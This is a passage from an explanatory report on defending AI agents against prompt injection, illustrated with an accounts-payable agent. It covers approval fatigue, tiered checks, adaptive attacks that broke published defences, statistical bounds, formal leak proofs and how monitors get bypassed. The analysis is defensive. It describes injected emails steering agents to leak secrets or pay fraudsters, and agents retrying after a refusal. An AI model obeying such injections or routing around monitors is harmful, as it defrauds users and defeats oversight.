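Approval fatigue is the loss of attention from approving many requests. Anthropic found that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, but this doesn't prove that they were careless, because nearly all the requests may have been harmless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic reviewer for OpenAI's Codex that approves about 99% of requests. Better evidence of carelessness comes from Anthropic's later experiment, in which paid testers refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands.

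*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited budget. Someone who gets five requests a day can read each one, but with 500 they are likely to be clicking "approve" automatically by the three-hundredth. Reviewers' judgement is also an imperfect standard, since people who rated the risk of 125 agent actions agreed only moderately with one another.

Many users avoid the prompts. Trębacz and colleagues found that some switched to a mode without restrictions, and others allowed every command beginning with "python". According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of Claude Code approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5%, so some of them were probably watching the agent instead of approving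 each action.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of them. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files.

Reducing the number of prompts may not be enough. In Yan's main experiment, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

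| Arrangement | Prompts | Total time | Unrequested actions blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person approves every action | 18.0 | 142 s | 59.6% |
| Model allows some actions and asks about the rest | 10.0 | 120 s | 53.9% |
| Person sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 129 s | 39.6% |

The people who set rules chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The experiment is a limited test of fatigue because it took only a few minutes and the actions had no real consequences. Assignment to groups also wasn't fully random, because the later recruits all went into the third group.

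Better prompts could help people use the attention they have. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends showing whether an action can be undone. For example, a request to pay account 9026 could warn the clerk that the company may not get the money back.

### Checking in proportion to risk

A company can reduce most of these costs by using cheap checks first and expensive ones only where they are needed. If a cheap check costs *c*₁ per action and passes a share *q* of actions to a check that costs *c*₂, the average cost is

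*c*₁ + *q* × *c*₂

In a sample of Codex's use inside OpenAI, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed within a sandbox and needed no review. The automatic reviewer examined the other 720 and refused 7. The agent found a safer alternative for 4 of those and stopped to ask the user about the other 3. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times. If the sandbox check took a millisecond and each review took a second, the checks would add an average of 73 milliseconds per action.

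Cursor, which makes a coding agent, uses a similar arrangement. Its classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once.

As with auto mode's two stages, the slower check never examines what the faster one approves. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* recommends a small, fast model for low-risk actions, even though that model stopped almost nothing in the same tests. Those actions would in effect go unchecked, which is acceptable only if the system has correctly classified them as low-risk.

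*Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts actions by how easily they can be undone: some can be reversed exactly, some can only be compensated for, some are difficult to recover from, and some are irreversible. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents were irreversible, so checking these closely would add little overhead on average. But Anthropic used a model to make that estimate from individual calls, and about half of the calls were in software engineering. An agent that pays invoices would have a much higher share of irreversible calls.

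An undo command makes an action safe only if someone also has a record of the earlier state, permission to restore it, and a tested way to do so without overwriting later work. Sorting actions by whether they can be undone may not reduce the number of approvals. When *Can You Undo It?* replayed recorded actions, a method that accounted for their outside effects covered more of the risky ones but required slightly more approvals for harmless ones.

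For the accounts-payable agent, the company might set the checks like this:

| Action | Can the company undo it? | Check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read an invoice | Nothing to undo | Provenance label |
| Draft a reply | Yes | None until the agent sends it |
| Pay the account on file | Only if the money comes back | Rule layer, plus a judge for unusual amounts |
| Change a stored account number | Yes, until a payment uses it | Clerk phones the supplier |
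| Pay a new account | Only if the money comes back | Clerk phones the supplier |

Changing a stored number needs a strict check even though it is easy to undo, because later payments depend on it.

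## How much assurance the checks give

A check is worth using only if it prevents enough harm, and developers' evidence that their checks do so varies widely in strength. The table lists the kinds of claim roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No attack in a fixed set succeeded | The defence stops those attacks | Attacks designed with the defence in mind |
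| An adaptive attacker failed | The defence withstood that attacker's methods and effort | Better methods and more attempts |
| The failure rate is below a stated bound | How often similar cases could fail, at a stated confidence | Cases unlike the ones in the sample |
| A proof rules out failure | No run of a mathematical model of the system breaks a stated property | Whether the property is the right one, and whether the real system matches the model |

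The order isn't strict. A statistical bound calculated from fixed attacks applies only to attacks like those, so it can give less assurance than a good adaptive test.

### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, measured how much the choice between fixed and adaptive attacks matters. They attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, choosing for each one the kind of attack they thought most likely to work. Some attacks came from automated search or from models trained to write them, and others came from an online contest with more than 500 participants. Most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but these attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

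AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the two defences that only mark text or repeat the user's request. An adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time on the same benchmark, so harder tasks don't explain the difference. Contestants found 265 successful attacks on the defence that marks text and 178 on the one that repeats the request.

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether anyone could break a defence, not how many resources that would take. The 90% figure therefore doesn't predict how often an ordinary fraudster would succeed. They also didn't test all twelve defences on the same benchmarks, so their results can't be used to rank them.

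Adaptive tests give stronger evidence that a defence fails than that it works. One successful attack shows that an attacker can beat the defence, but a failed attack may only mean that the attacker wasn't very good.

### Adaptive tests of rule-based defences

All twelve of those defences tried either to detect malicious text or to make the model resist it. With a rule layer on tool calls, fixed code can still refuse a payment even if an attacker persuades the model to make it. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tested one such layer, Progent, against an adaptive attacker. They used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, as both the agent and the policy writer. The attack targeted the policy writer, the only part of Progent that relies on a model's judgement.

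| AgentDojo application | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Messaging | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Oddly, the adaptive attack did worse than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that wording meant to reassure the policy writer was also less forceful towards the agent. If so, the 2.6% partly reflects a weak attack. The office tasks provide little evidence for or against Progent, because the agent ignored those injections even without a defence. Without these tasks, the means are about 38.7%, 6.4% and 4.0%.

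The paper describes its result as one small-scale data point, which seems right, because it covers one defence, one weak model and one handmade attack, on eight user tasks per application. Three runs gave similar results, but this shows only that the same attack keeps failing on the same tasks. The paper doesn't test an attack that stays within the tools the policy already allows, and it names this as the next experiment. The defence also reduced the share of tasks completed under the standard attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

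The results of other adaptive tests were broadly similar. Progent's developers had already attacked their own policy writer, using GPT-4o, and reported attack success rates of about 0.5% to 4.2%. *Only What You've Signed up For* (Cardei, Pinto and colleagues, October 2026) tested CoDA, a system for diffusion language models. These models draft a whole output and refine it over many steps. At each step, CoDA rules out tool names and arguments that the task's policy forbids, so the agent never finishes writing a forbidden call. The attacker could try 100 versions of an injection in each scenario, and another model explained why each attempt had failed.

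When people had checked and revised the policies, no attack succeeded in any of the four AgentDojo applications with either model tested. When a language model wrote each policy from the user's request and nobody checked it, attacks succeeded in about 10% of the banking scenarios and none in the other three applications. The enforcement was the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the policies.

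The attacker saw only the agent's actions, not the policy. Cardei and colleagues argue that seeing the policy wouldn't have helped, because the enforcement doesn't depend on how an injection is worded. That holds if the policy is sound, but an attacker who could read a flawed policy could target its gaps, so 10% may be too low in that case.

The adaptive attacks on KAIROS and Trident also succeeded at most 10% of the time. Adaptive attacks have so far succeeded much less often against rule-based defences than against the twelve defences, and the known failures mostly involve a model or a person making a judgement. But nobody has yet attacked rule-based defences with the range of methods that Nasr and colleagues used.

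Good results with one kind of agent may also fail to carry over to another. Nguyen and colleagues adapted Progent's rules to agents that work through shell commands and tested them with fixed attacks on five models. The rules didn't clearly reduce attack success on any model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, attack success as judged by a language model rose from 6.5% to 27.1%. Four models had figures for completed work, and on three of them the agents completed less than 40% as many tasks as they did without the rules. Nguyen and colleagues limit their conclusion to their own adaptation of Progent.

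### What a test with no failures can show

Suppose an attack succeeds with probability *p* and a tester runs *n* independent trials. The chance that none succeeds is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest *p* that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

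This is the rule of three. After 300 independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%.

The rule applies to Trajectory Labs' test of auto mode, in which none of the 720 injection attempts against each of three Claude models succeeded. According to Anthropic, which hadn't seen the scenarios, there were 72 scenarios, each run ten times per model. If all 720 runs were independent, the upper bound on the injection success rate for each model would be 3/720, or about 0.4%.

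The runs probably weren't independent. An attack that fails against a model once will often fail the next time too, since the web page, the task and the injection are the same. If repeating a scenario always gave the same result, the test would amount to only 72 independent trials, and the bound would be 3/72, or about 4%. Between these extremes, a standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + 9*ρ*, where *ρ* is the correlation between runs of one scenario. A correlation of 0.5 leaves the equivalent of about 131 independent runs and a bound of 2.3%. The correlation can't be estimated from this test, because every run had the same outcome.

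More scenarios would therefore have been more informative than more repeats. To show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, a company would need about 30,000 independent scenarios with no failures. Testing two judges separately and multiplying their bounds wouldn't save much effort, because two judges can amount to only 1.3 independent layers.

Whichever bound is right, it applies only to attacks like those in the test. Trajectory Labs had optimised its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so they weren't adapted to the newer models or to auto mode. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack in August 2026 that was outside the test's scenarios and succeeded in most of a small number of runs against Opus 5 in auto mode. This doesn't contradict the test, because a low average rate across its scenarios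 doesn't rule out a high rate for an attack outside them. Anthropic replied that auto mode is a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, and that the real security boundary is operating-system isolation together with limits on network access.

Opus 5 had no successful attacks against it in 129 browser scenarios, but The Decoder notes that this result holds only with auto mode switched on. The test therefore measured the model together with its checks, so it is weaker evidence that the model would resist attacks without them.

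### A proof about leaks

A proof can cover every attack that fits its assumptions, including ones that nobody has thought of. But it needs a precise definition of security, which is difficult to write for agents. For example, non-interference requires that nothing an outsider sees depends on private data, so an assistant could not tell anyone when its user is free for a meeting.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) borrows a definition of security from research on processors that can leak data by running instructions ahead of time. The definition compares the real agent with an imaginary reference agent whose model never follows instructions in untrusted text. Both agents run under the same monitor and follow the same plan, which a trusted planner fixes before either reads anything untrusted. The real agent is relatively secure if it leaks nothing that the reference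 agent doesn't also leak.

For a system *X*, let Leak(*X*, *s*, *s*′) mean that an attacker can tell the secret *s* from the secret *s*′: there are two runs, one with each secret, in which the attacker sends the same messages but observes different things. Relative security then requires, for every pair of secrets,

Leak(agent, *s*, *s*′) ⇒ Leak(reference, *s*, *s*′)

In the paper's running example, a user named Alice asks her agent to summarise an email. The agent looks up her private account number, reads the email and shows her a summary. It can also fetch web pages, although this task doesn't require it. The email comes from an attacker and tells the agent to request a page from the attacker's site in a way that reveals the account number. Suppose the number is either 1111 or 2222:

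| System | Attacker sees if it is 1111 | Attacker sees if it is 2222 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reference agent | Nothing | Nothing |
| Agent that obeys the email | A request revealing 1111 | A request revealing 2222 |
| The same agent with a fence | Nothing | Nothing |

The fence is a rule in the monitor that withdraws the web tool as soon as the agent reads untrusted text. The model can still follow the email's instructions and request the page, but the monitor silently blocks the request. Without the fence, the agent isn't relatively secure, because the attacker can distinguish two numbers that the reference agent keeps hidden.

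Dongol proves that this works for every plan if the monitor permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call by the time of the first untrusted read. If the agent reads the email, then looks up a secret and only then loses the tool, an injected call can go out before the tool is withdrawn. The proof checker Isabelle verified the theory and the verdicts on 25 small example agents, some secure and some not.

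The fence theorem assumes that each injection makes a single call, and that when the model follows an injection doesn't depend on the secrets or on the monitor's answers. Real agents often react to a refusal by trying something else, so they can violate the second assumption. The basic version also ignores timing and compares only runs in which the attacker receives the same number of messages between reads, so an attacker may still be able to learn something by counting messages.

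The definition accepts some behavior that a user wouldn't. Suppose Alice lets her agent send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, and an injection makes it send the calendar to someone who hasn't. This counts as secure because the attacker could have obtained the calendar with a genuine request. A stranger case is an agent that tells people whether their guess at a secret code is correct. The definition still accepts an injection that makes the agent send the whole code, because for any two possible codes, some guess would have received different answers. Dongol also gives a stricter definition that rejects this case by not letting the reference agent's input depend on the secret.

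A monitor that refuses everything is also relatively secure, since it makes the reference agent equally useless. The company would have to test separately whether the agent can still pay its invoices.

The theory's biggest limitation for the accounts-payable agent is that it covers leaks but not injections that make an agent act without revealing anything. If the false bank notice causes a payment of a fixed amount to 9026, the fraudster gets the money but learns no secret, so this isn't a failure under relative security. PerMIT's theorem about approved values covers payments, but it doesn't establish that those values are true. Proofs can also establish limits, as the self-improvement theorem does for acceptance tests.

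### Combining guarantees

A company with a proven monitor and a proven memory system doesn't automatically have a proven agent. Dongol shows what else it needs by splitting the fence proof into obligations on the agent and obligations on the monitor. The agent may make injected requests only while it is "tainted", meaning that untrusted text is in its context. It becomes tainted only through a read that the monitor has allowed. The monitor must enter a "deny mode" at every such read, refuse the dangerous requests while in that mode, and leave it only when a fresh session empties the model's context. One condition connects the two sides:

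tainted(agent) ⇒ deny mode(monitor)

If both sides meet their obligations, this condition holds at every step, and the combined system is relatively secure. Engineers can then prove the monitor's part once and reuse the proof for every plan.

The condition is easy to break without changing the monitor. Suppose the accounts-payable agent reads the false notice on Monday and saves a note about it. When a new session begins on Tuesday, the monitor restores the payment tool, as its specification allows. The harness then adds Monday's note to the prompt as if it were trusted. The agent is tainted again, but the monitor has detected no untrusted read and isn't in deny mode. Both the monitor and the memory system worked correctly, but the condition depends on new sessions being free of untrusted text, which the memory system doesn't guarantee. The condition would hold again if the memory system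 labelled the note as untrusted and the monitor checked every retrieval.

In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) observed a similar failure in running software. A coding agent had to upload a status report to an approved service. A guard checked where each request was going, and a sandbox blocked the agent's own network access. A third program outside the sandbox sent the requests that the guard had approved. Each part followed its rule, but no rule covered the contents of a request, so when an injection got the agent to add a secret, the guard approved the destination and the third program delivered the secret.

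They tested several arrangements in two main sets of runs, 110 and 300 in number:

| Arrangement | Attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sandbox alone | No harm observed | 6 of 8 and 12 of 24 |
| Guard, sandbox and delivery of approved requests | Secrets delivered | All |
| The same, with a search for secrets in the contents | Two attacks in the larger set still got a secret out | All |

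The uploads caused all the failures in the first row, because a sandbox with no network access can't send a report. In a later experiment, a rule that allowed only the exact expected report stopped the attack in both runs, but it also rejected a harmless report each time because the formatting differed. Ignoring formatting differences let the harmless report through and still stopped the attack. The study used one model, few tasks and no adaptive attacker, so it shows that this kind of failure can happen but not how common it is.

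Singh and Srinivasa measured harm from the resulting files and messages, because a log of the guard's decisions can record a block even if the data gets out another way. Their automatic detector still missed three disclosures in one set of runs, so the reliability of a count of zero successful attacks also depends on the detector.

Physical machines have the same dependence between guarantees, as when a robot's braking rule relies on a limit to the distance sensor's error.

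### What the company still has to trust

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) lists its trusted base as the monitor, the policy, the tools' code, the software that tracks untrusted data, and the channel through which people approve actions. The model isn't on the list, and one of the paper's simulated attackers controls it completely. The paper's threat model excludes attackers who compromise any part of the trusted base. For the accounts-payable agent, the trusted base consists of the labels, the policy, the enforcement code and the person who confirms.

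The labels have to be right when the harness first assigns them. Narisetty and colleagues found that none of the systems they surveyed specified this step well enough, including details such as which email header or part of a message determines the label. Some sources look more trustworthy than they are. Dongol points out that a calendar isn't a trusted source if outsiders can add invitations to it. The same is true of the company's supplier file if suppliers can edit their own entries through a website.

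The policy has to forbid the right things, and CoDA's failures in banking show that a policy written by a model may not do so. Someone in finance who knows how the company pays its suppliers therefore needs to review the policy.

The enforcement code has to work correctly, and the agent's actions have to pass through it. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, 2026) lists 15 routes by which an agent's decision can take effect, including calls to remote tools and background programs that keep running after the call that started them ends. It compares eight arrangements, ranging from no checks to checks inside the operating system's kernel, its innermost part. A gateway in front of remote tools checks only the calls that pass through it. Five of the 15 routes bypass every arrangement except the one in the kernel.

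The kernel's records show that a program opened a connection but not what it sent, so a check there could detect that the agent contacted the bank but could not read the account number. If the agent can write and run its own programs, the company may need both a check on payment requests and an operating-system rule that blocks every other connection to the bank. Toyoda and colleagues tested only four of the 15 routes experimentally and derived the results for the others by analysis.

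The person who confirms an action has to know what the approval covers. In another of Dongol's examples, Alice approves a reply, and the monitor then lets the next message through, whatever it is. An injected call can use up the approval to send her private data, and the monitor then blocks her real reply. Tying the approval to the exact text prevents this. A much smaller leak remains, because an attacker who can time the messages may still learn whether the private data matches the reply.

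The person also has to keep paying attention. Paid testers in Anthropic's experiment refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same. A guarantee that depends on a clerk's approval can therefore weaken over a working day even if the code, labels and policy don't change.
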